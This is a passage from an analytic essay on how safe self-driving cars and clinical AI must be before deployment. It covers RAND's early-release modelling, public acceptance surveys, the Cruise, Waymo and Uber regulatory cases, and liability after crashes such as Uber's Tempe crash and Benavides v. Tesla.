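That condition is stricter than a positive balance. Suppose 80 of the original 100 victims were in cars and 20 were on foot, and the fleet kills 25 of each. Total deaths have halved, but walking has become 25% more dangerous, and no one can tell pedestrians that the change was in their interest. The fleet would still be safer than the average driver, but the added risk to pedestrians would count against it under the British draft, because one of its principles is to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

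### The argument for early deployment

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known case for a low safety threshold in a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*. They modeled American road deaths under policies that allow self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, and under policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios, varying how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and how much safer ordinary cars become. Waiting did not save lives in the long run in any scenario.

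RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

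The source of the extra half a million lives is easier to see in a simplified version of the model. If the cars don't change how much people drive, then

lives saved in a year = D × s × r

where D is the number of deaths there would have been without the cars, s is the share of miles they drive and r is the reduction in the death rate on those miles. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars that drove a tenth of the miles and were 10% safer would have saved 370 of them. Cars that drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer would have saved more than 26,000. So almost none of the benefit comes in the years when the cars are barely better than people. Early release wins because widespread use of very safe cars arrives sooner.

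RAND's argument for early release assumes that the cars will improve faster once many of them are on the road, but in these two scenarios the faster improvement matters little. If D stays constant and both adoption and safety rise linearly, waiting saves 51% as many lives as early release, close to RAND's 53%. If the early cars take until 2040 to become 90% safer, no sooner than under the waiting policy, early release loses only about 2% of its benefit. But if they never get beyond 10% safer, early release saves less than a quarter as many lives as waiting. The cars must therefore keep improving after release, whether or not release causes the improvement. A regulator who adopts a low threshold has good reason to raise it over time.

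The case for early release also assumes that early harm doesn't provoke a backlash. Kalra said that the outcry over a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry, and that the right threshold is "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The backlash would have to be severe to make early release worse than waiting. If a crash soon after release took every self-driving car off the road until 2040, the result would be roughly the same as if the country had waited, unless the memory of the crash also slowed adoption afterwards.

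Experience so far suggests that a backlash against one company can destroy it without stopping the technology. Cruise closed, but Waymo has driven most of its miles since Cruise lost its permits. People can also become more willing to use a service while their opinion of the company worsens. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, this happened with Waymo among Americans during 2026, when more of them were willing to consider using it. A worse crash could still lead to a broader ban.

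The least examined premise is that the gains reach the people who bear the risk. RAND adds up lives without regard to whose they are. Unlike passengers, pedestrians don't choose the car, and people who share the road with the early models bear a risk whose benefits mostly come decades later. If the cars are safer for each group when they are released, nobody has much reason to object. Waymo's record is encouraging because its largest reductions include injuries to pedestrians. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites an earlier study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favorably than drivers did. But the premise would fail for a system released while it was still worse than people, in the hope that it would learn. Kalra raised that possibility when she asked whether to allow the cars on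 the road while they were still "like teenage drivers".

When RAND published the report, Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company he had co-founded, and he had earlier worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor the companies influenced the work.

Waymo's injury rate is already about 80% below its human benchmark, so for injuries, the choice between deploying cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers and waiting until they are 90% safer is largely out of date. The choice still matters for newer fleets and for clinical software that has just begun to act without human review.

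### Is Waymo's record like a drug trial stopped early?

Jonathan Slotkin argued in a December 2025 New York Times essay that Waymo's data were strong enough to justify a rapid expansion of self-driving cars. He compared the situation to a drug trial that researchers end early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. In the NHPR interview *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, he said the cars could eliminate crashes as a leading cause of death in the United States.

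A drug trial that stops early has several safeguards that Waymo's record lacks, including randomization. Chance decides who gets the drug, so the two groups should be alike in every other respect. Nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo and to human drivers. Randomization matters most when an effect is small, because an unnoticed difference between the groups could then explain it. Such a difference is unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage in serious crashes, which is large, so the lack of randomization mainly makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

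A trial also has a monitoring board, independent of the company, that reviews the results on a schedule fixed in advance. The schedule matters because repeated checking produces false alarms. A board that looked five times and stopped whenever the result passed the usual 5% test would have about a 14% chance of finding a difference where none existed, so boards demand much stronger evidence at early looks. Waymo has no such board or schedule, and publishes its own comparison every few months. Its low count of serious crashes would still satisfy any reasonable stopping rule, because the probability of so low a count by luck alone is far below one in a billion. But a board also protects people from a company that would rather not look for harm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has checked Waymo's crash rates, but it cannot suspend the service.

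The third safeguard is a fixed product, and its absence weakens the analogy most. After a drug trial, patients receive the same drug that was tested, whereas Waymo's record covers a series of software versions. More importantly, Slotkin's conclusion was about autonomous vehicles in general, but Waymo's results support deploying only more Waymo cars under similar conditions. When a trial shows that one cancer drug works, doctors do not start prescribing another company's untested drug that is meant to do the same thing.

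In the essay, Slotkin also applied the result to deaths, citing the 39,000 Americans who had died in crashes in the previous year, but Waymo's measured benefit is in injuries. A monitoring board might well stop a trial because a drug prevented serious injuries, but it would not then say the drug had been shown to save lives.

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) that the essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo", but he still found it compelling. He also found an opposing argument compelling. It came from a co-writer of the book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who thought it odd that testing continued after so many deaths, when a drug trial with as many would have stopped for an investigation. The co-writer added that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway.

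This misdescribes how trials work. Patients die in many cancer trials, so the board compares the number of deaths in each group and stops the trial if the drug appears to be making things worse, not whenever someone dies. It is true, though, that investigators must report and examine individual deaths that the drug may have caused, even when the overall figures look good. Deaths that a self-driving car may have caused need the same scrutiny, even when the accident rate is favorable.

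In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organized an open letter from doctors and nurses, which 18 other clinicians initially signed. According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*, the letter urged states and cities to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage deployment where the data support it. It named efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington State, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. Its main evidence was the study by Waymo employees of the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles.

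The letter is more careful than the essay. Its signatories see a problem in the fact that only Waymo publishes the data clinicians need, and they want federal rules requiring every company to report enough for a fair comparison. Deployment "where the data supports it" would then require a separate judgment for each company, which fixes the worst flaw in the trial analogy.

Slotkin told Axios that neither he nor Topol is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in any self-driving car company. He is an executive at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, and co-founded Scrub Capital, which invests in young health care companies. Those interests are more relevant to any conclusions he might draw about medical AI than to his conclusions about cars.

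### What the public asks for

RAND's early scenario depends on customers accepting a car that is only 10% safer than an average driver. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 Americans and analyzed the 1,745 complete responses. Half the respondents chose the minimum safety they would require of a self-driving Uber or Lyft, on a scale from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents at all). The other half answered the same question about a human driver whose safety record the company had calculated. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average.

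Each person also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did, and the median answer was 66%. People who thought they were safer than a given level were much less willing to ride in a car at that level, and whether they thought so predicted their willingness better than age or sex did. A second survey of 896 people used percentile ranks, so that respondents could place themselves below average, and showed the same pattern. In the first survey, people were somewhat less willing to ride with software than with an equally safe human at safety levels of 75% and above.

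Shariff and his co-authors describe the self-ratings as inflated, and to some extent they must be. But most drivers can be safer than the average, because a minority of drunk, tired or reckless drivers cause so many of the crashes. On the rough figures above, a sober and attentive driver has about half the average risk of a fatal crash. Switching to a car that is 10% safer than the average driver would nearly double that risk. Such a driver is right to refuse, even though the same car would save lives if it replaced a random selection of drivers. The careful driver is therefore a better standard than the average one for a product intended to take over driving from careful people.

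Liu, Yang and Xu gave 499 people in China a series of death rates, from one person in a thousand each year to one in ten million, and asked whether each was acceptable, rather than asking them to name a number. About half judged the rates for ordinary traffic and the rest for self-driving traffic. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept. The rate for self-driving cars was four to five times lower.

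Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The average ratio for deaths was 5.5, compared with 4.7 in China. They then asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each exactly as safe as the average driver. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, and lower trust in it explained the difference better than fear did.

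These ratios would make a poor legal threshold. Half of the Korean respondents would accept about 1 death per 100,000 people each year from human driving, but the actual rate was more than eight times that. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the acceptable one. By the standard people stated, neither country should allow human driving. The surveys show that people hold machines to a stricter standard, but the absolute numbers are closer to what people hope for than to what they require before a technology is used. The same is true of the stricter result from the first Chinese survey, in which half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

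Recent polls find widespread unease:

- In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.
- Most Londoners in YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* were uncomfortable too, although they tended to think that the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.
- In Los Angeles County, where Waymo is well established, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed between February and May 2026 had recently used a driverless taxi, and most doubted their safety, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).
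- Texans supported the cars in a June 2026 poll but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, as Ardary (2026), in *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles*, reported.
- By October, Americans in general appeared to be warming to robotaxis, though many still had concerns, according to Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*.

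The London result suggests that a better accident rate alone won't remove the discomfort, because people who already expect the cars to match human drivers are still uncomfortable. In workshops for the British government, participants accepted the "careful and competent" standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. They described it in terms of behavior rather than statistics.

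Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, studied concerns that people raised without being surveyed. They collected discussions from 14 medical communities on Reddit between 2020 and 2026, and used software to identify 6,514 that raised concerns about security, privacy or trust in medical AI. About 32% of these concerned human oversight and about 30% clinical safety, while less than 2% concerned personally identifying information. Because the researchers selected discussions that raised concerns, the figures describe what worried people discuss and can't be used to estimate how many people are worried. The communities also include clinicians, whose jobs the software may affect. Still, the emphasis on oversight resembles the Texans' demand for accountability, since both groups want more than a low rate of harm.

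Public demand for safety should probably carry different weight for different decisions. A person who wants a car to be five times safer can decline to ride in it, and the law need not impose that preference on others. The legal minimum exists mainly to protect people who have no choice about sharing the road with the car.

### The comparator in medicine

Most drivers who let a car drive itself would have made the trip anyway, so the alternative is a human driver of some kind. In medicine, the alternative may be an average clinician, a specialist or no care at all, and the same software can look excellent compared with one and unacceptable compared with another.

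In an example with invented but realistic numbers, 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have diabetic eye disease. An eye specialist would find 95 of those cases, screening software would find 87, and an average primary care doctor would find 50. Half the patients never see a specialist, and nobody else examines their eyes.

The software falls short of the specialist's standard because it misses 13 of 100 cases, while the specialist misses 5. It easily beats the primary care doctor. Under the existing arrangement, only half the patients get an examination, which finds about 48 cases. Using the software for everyone would find 87. Using it only for patients who would otherwise go unexamined, and leaving the rest with the specialist, would find about 91.

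The best policy here limits the software to the patients for whom it is an improvement, which makes the comparator part of the operational design domain. A patient with a good specialist is like the careful driver, who loses by switching to a machine that is only better than average, whereas a patient without one has much more to gain. If regulators had to choose one policy for all 1,000 patients, the software would find more disease than the specialists if more than about 8% of patients would otherwise go unexamined.

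"Better than nothing" is a low standard, but software can still fail to meet it. The comparison has to include what happens after the software gives its answer. Many illnesses get better without treatment, and a wrong prescription can injure someone who would have recovered. False alarms also add to specialists' workload. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of the 900 healthy people, 90 would need an appointment in a place that may already have too few specialists.

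Introducing the software can also change the alternative it is compared with. A clinic might install it for patients who cannot see a specialist, find that it is cheap, and then stop paying for specialists, leaving all its patients with Wachter's "economy class." Those who used to see a specialist would be worse off, yet the clinic could truthfully report that the software is better than the care they would otherwise get, which is none. A regulator who permits software because patients lack alternatives should therefore record what care was available beforehand and check later that it is still available.

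The two aims of the British Act offer a way to handle this. The first, a fixed human standard, would stop the software from making mistakes that any competent clinician would avoid, such as prescribing a drug to a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. Developers can test for many such mistakes before release, as driving examiners test for failures to stop. The second, that people should be better off than they would otherwise be, would allow software that is worse than a specialist to serve patients who don't have one. Software that met only the second aim might do more good than harm overall, but it would expose the patients with the fewest alternatives to errors that nobody would tolerate from a doctor.

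## Accountability: why regulators stop systems with low accident rates

A company can lose permission to run a fleet even if the fleet is safer than careful drivers. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, although their injury rate on city streets was about 80% below the human benchmark and the incidents that prompted the order had injured nobody. The state was judging Waymo on accountability rather than on its injury rate.

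Accountability means that a company operating automated systems tells the truth about failures, obeys the rules and the officials who enforce them, fixes faults permanently, and stops operating when a regulator orders it to. A company can fail to do any of these things without having another crash.

### Telling the truth: the Cruise case

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact, so the car started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

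Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. Staff tried to show officials the full video, apparently over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. It received the full video ten days later, after hearing about the dragging from another agency. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that staff had intended to deceive anyone.

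On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy and test cars without a driver, citing the danger from the cars and the misleading account of the crash. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. It then recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted submitting a false report.

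These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage, and Cruise never got them back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The crash and the false report were not the only causes of the closure, but by then Cruise had gone 14 months without driverless service in San Francisco while Waymo expanded there.

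Omitting the dragging did not improve Cruise's crash rate. The first impact had already made this an injury crash, and it would have counted as one crash even if Cruise had described it fully. Cruise had reported that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. That kind of comparison would have been the same whether Cruise's account of the crash was complete or false.

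The regulators did not know about a defect that might have caused any Cruise car to pull over with a person trapped underneath. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million. Nobody could have found a fault that rare by counting crashes, but regulators would have learned of it the next morning if the company had given them an honest account.

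California has since expanded its power to demand information from companies. The rules that took effect in 2026, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, let the department require a company to identify every incident of a given kind and hand over video, the software version and a list of the measures taken. They also treat "exacerbation of injury" as a separate risk from causing an injury, a distinction that closely fits the Cruise crash.

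### Obeying the rules and the people who enforce them

Traffic law forbids many things that usually hurt no one. Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because a child may run into the road. Usually no child does, so a car can illegally pass the bus without affecting its crash rate.

Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses, which may partly explain the behavior (NHTSA, 2025, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school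 bus safety violations*). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

Waymo's cars may well be better than people at stopping for school buses too. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services estimates from a one-day count by bus drivers that Americans illegally pass stopped school buses about 40 million times a school year, or around 12 times per million miles of driving. Waymo's cars had driven about 30 million miles in Austin and Atlanta by June 2026, so 25 violations would be less than one per million miles. The schools may have missed some violations, and their counts may cover only part of that driving, but the gap is wide.

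However, a low accident rate doesn't excuse a fix that doesn't work. A ticket gives a human driver a reason to stop next time, but a ticket for a driverless car has no effect unless the company changes the software. Enforcing traffic law against these cars therefore depends on the company's fixes working.

Police and firefighters have a related problem because they often need a driver to do something unusual immediately. Before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, collected examples in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Cruise cars had driven through active fire scenes and over downed power lines, and a firefighter had to break one car's window to get the car out of the way. Another time, 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their operations center and blocked the street. If a stopped car one day kept someone from reaching a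 hospital in time, as Cummings warned could happen, crash statistics would not include the death either.

Since July 2026, California police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order them to clear their cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

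### Faults that come back: Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company recorded six events in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, 2026, in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo traced this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

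Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The day before, it had suspended all service in four other cities because of extreme weather, after some cars had driven into floodwater (SFist, 2026). The company said in a statement it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified regulators itself (The Washington Times, 2026).

The recall that followed in June covered the 3,871 cars able to drive on freeways without a driver, not the whole fleet, as Slotkin had described it. By June 29 all of them had new software that gave construction zones a higher priority. The software also slowed the car and improved its response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo's filing dates the return to freeways to June 25, while news reports put it in late July, perhaps because they counted only trips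 with passengers.

On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

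The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits on November 11. It had found that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where construction crews were at work. A DMV spokesperson stressed that the latest incidents had come after the May restrictions and corrections (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The order became public on November 17 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo also paused freeway operations in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It kept running on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week.

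Two days later Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That is more than in June, partly because it includes cars with Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system.

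| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Car enters a freeway construction zone and drives through it at speed | On all affected cars by June 29 |
| November 2026, closed lanes | 4,488 | Car enters a closed freeway lane and keeps driving | None by November 30; Waymo is keeping cars off freeways |
| November 2026, manual traffic control | 4,488 | Car may not stay stopped when an officer directs it to | Complete on November 6 |

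The closed-lane recall lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection, where a car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly obstructed the officer.

At the end of November, the freeway ban was still in force, and the DMV had given no date for lifting it. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must first provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. Meanwhile, the company is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

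Waymo's own chronology makes it hard to accept its description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". The May incidents repeated April's, and November's were the third round. The causes may have differed, since the cars missed signs in April and misjudged priorities in May. Each fix may therefore have worked, with a new cause then producing the same result. If so, Waymo's tests had covered too few of the ways a road crew can close a lane.

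### Accepting a halt

Waymo has done better on this duty than on keeping faults corrected. It voluntarily stopped freeway driving in the spring, and in November it did more than California's order required.

In December 2016, Uber started carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with a test driver at the wheel but no state testing permit. The California DMV told it to stop. Uber refused, arguing that cars with a driver watching did not need a permit, and kept going for a week until the DMV revoked the registrations of its 16 cars. It then moved them to Arizona. The dispute was about who had the authority to decide, so Uber would have been just as wrong if its cars had never hit anything.

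Under the 2026 rules, an immediate restriction stays in force while the company contests it. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. Keeping the restriction in force can be unfair to a company that turns out to be right, but lifting it during an appeal would leave the public unprotected for weeks while nobody knew who was right. The rules also allow the DMV to restrict a permit instead of suspending it entirely. Cruise lost all its driverless service in the state, while Waymo lost only its freeway service.

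### Overreaction or early warning?

On one reading of the California order, regulators react to what they can see and cost lives that they can't. Video of a robotaxi dodging police spreads within hours, and ordinary crashes hardly make the news. About 900 Americans a year die in crashes in work zones, nearly all of which involve human drivers, and no state has responded by closing its freeways to people. If a regulator removes a safer car, some of its passengers will ride with human drivers instead, and a few of those will be hurt. Slotkin has made the same general complaint. Reimer told Sataua that people get into these cars expecting them to work perfectly, and that they shouldn't. (He also thinks that the cars must become "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to expand, so he is only half an ally.)

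On the other reading, repeated failure after a fix is evidence of a danger that hasn't yet shown up in crash counts. Cummings argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it can go unnoticed until particular circumstances expose it. Every car running the same software also has the same error. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, which seven unconnected human drivers would be unlikely to do. A fault like this can quickly go from causing no injuries to causing several.

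Waymo's crash record covers only surface streets, so it can't show which of these readings is right, but we can roughly estimate how many deaths a freeway ban might cause. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 200 million a year. Suppose a tenth of those miles would have been on freeways. At the national average of one death per 80 million miles, human drivers covering those 20 million miles would cause a quarter of a death. So even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone, the ban would lead to at most about one extra death every four years. The real number is probably lower, because freeways are safer than most roads and many riders will take a Waymo by surface streets instead.

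On the other side, there were eleven incidents involving closures in 40 days, a pace of about 100 a year. The ban would save lives on balance if more than one in 400 of these incidents killed someone, such as a road worker. If half of Waymo's miles were on freeways, the threshold would be one in 80. Eleven incidents without a collision are far too few to rule out either rate. By the zero-event method used for crash rates, they are compatible with a collision in nearly one incident out of four, and they are even less reassuring than that because several cars made the same mistake together.

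If the fleet were a hundred times larger and its cars had a proven record on freeways, a ban might lead to 25 more deaths a year. A regulator would then need much stronger evidence to justify it.

Better data could settle much of the dispute. The most useful figure would be wrongful entries per closure encountered, before and after the June fix, with the same figure for human drivers. If the fix cut Waymo's rate by 90% and the November incidents merely reflected more driving, or if human drivers enter closed lanes just as often, the charge that the DMV overreacted would be much stronger. Recordings of Waymo's cars slowing down and keeping well away from workers would also help the company's case. If the rate hardly changed after the fix, or cars passed close to crews at speed, the DMV was right to act before anyone died. Waymo has most of this information and the DMV can demand it, but neither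 has published it.

On the public evidence, the early-warning reading is stronger for the freeways. Two rounds of corrections failed to keep the cars out of construction zones, and the ban does little harm while it lasts. California also doesn't seem hostile to the company in general. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the state approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle in August. The school-bus case is closer. Waymo's rate of violations there may be well below that of human drivers, so a ban would be hard to defend on present evidence, but NHTSA has so far only opened an inquiry.

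### A diagnostic system that repeats a known error

The same conflict can arise in a hospital. Suppose software issues chest X-ray reports without a radiologist checking them. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the software reads 50,000 X-rays in six months, 500 of which show something serious. Radiologists would miss 50 of those, and the software misses about 20.

The software is known to be weaker on X-rays of patients who are lying down, because air from a collapsed lung then gathers in a different place and is harder to see. Over six months, the hospital X-rays ten patients with a collapsed lung while they are lying down. The software misses five of them, while radiologists would have missed two. The maker issues an update and tells the hospital that the software now misses only one such case in 20.

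Over the next six months there are ten more of these patients, and the software misses four. If the maker's figure were right, the chance of four or more misses would be about one in a thousand. The results are close to what we would expect if the update had done nothing. But the overall record is still excellent, with 19 misses compared with the 50 expected from radiologists, so anyone watching only the average would see no reason to act.

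The hospital has three options for the following six months, if nothing else changes:

| Decision | Serious findings missed |
|---|---|
| Keep using the software for everyone | 19 |
| Give X-rays of patients lying down to radiologists | 17 |
| Withdraw the software | 50 |

Withdrawing the software would be the overreaction that critics of regulators fear, because it would leave 31 more patients undiagnosed. Restricting its use on X-rays taken lying down is similar to California's freeway ban. The restriction prevents only two missed diagnoses, but those are especially important because patients who have X-rays lying down are often too ill to stand.

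The failed update also casts doubt on the maker's other corrections. If the maker fixed six earlier faults and tested all the fixes in the same way, the hospital should have somebody else test them before relying on them. The problem is much worse if the maker knew about the four new misses and didn't report them, because no radiologist looks at most of these images and the figure of 19 may depend on what the maker chooses to report. The hospital would then have good reason to suspend the software until independent readers had checked a sample of its work, even though the table appears to show that suspending it would lead to more deaths.

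To apply the restriction, the hospital also has to know which patients it covers. A car's software can usually detect whether the car is on a freeway, but an X-ray file may not reliably record whether the patient was lying down. If it doesn't, the hospital cannot separate the ten dangerous cases from the rest. Until it records every patient's position, it must either accept the known fault or stop using the software.

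## Who is blamed and who pays

Suspending a permit may prevent another accident, but it doesn't help people who have already been hurt. After a crash or a wrong diagnosis, people must determine what caused the harm, who deserves the blame, who is legally liable and who will pay the victim. The answers can differ. For example, faulty software might cause a death, newspapers might blame the person at the wheel, a court might hold the manufacturer liable, and an insurer might pay.

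### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish applied this idea to blame. When a complex automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The automation handed control to the pilots after a mechanical failure, and they misjudged what the plane was doing. Elish points out that an autopilot meets certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The standards don't cover how well a person can use that time, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

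Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians couldn't see the fault, and because the public heard about it nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they appear to have been able to stop it.

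### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Elish, that braking would probably have stopped the car in time.

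Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down just before the impact. Tempe's police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and left open the possibility of charging Vasquez. A county prosecutor later found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash.

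So the company paid, and the safety driver was convicted. The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because Vasquez did have some control. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major crashes, concluded that the main cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. (She denied using it.) But the board also faulted Uber for assessing its risks poorly, supervising its test drivers badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. Vasquez made none of those decisions. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for not watching, but the criminal case left out everyone who had designed a job that made inattention so likely.

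### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance software on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

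An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a fatal Autopilot crash, but the driver in that case had been drinking. Benavides was the first such trial in which the victims were bystanders, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

| | Full damages | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
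| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Tesla owes them only its own share of the compensation, $42.6 million, and not McGee's share of about $86 million. Some states instead apply joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any party at fault. Tesla could then have owed up to $129 million in compensation, less whatever McGee had paid.

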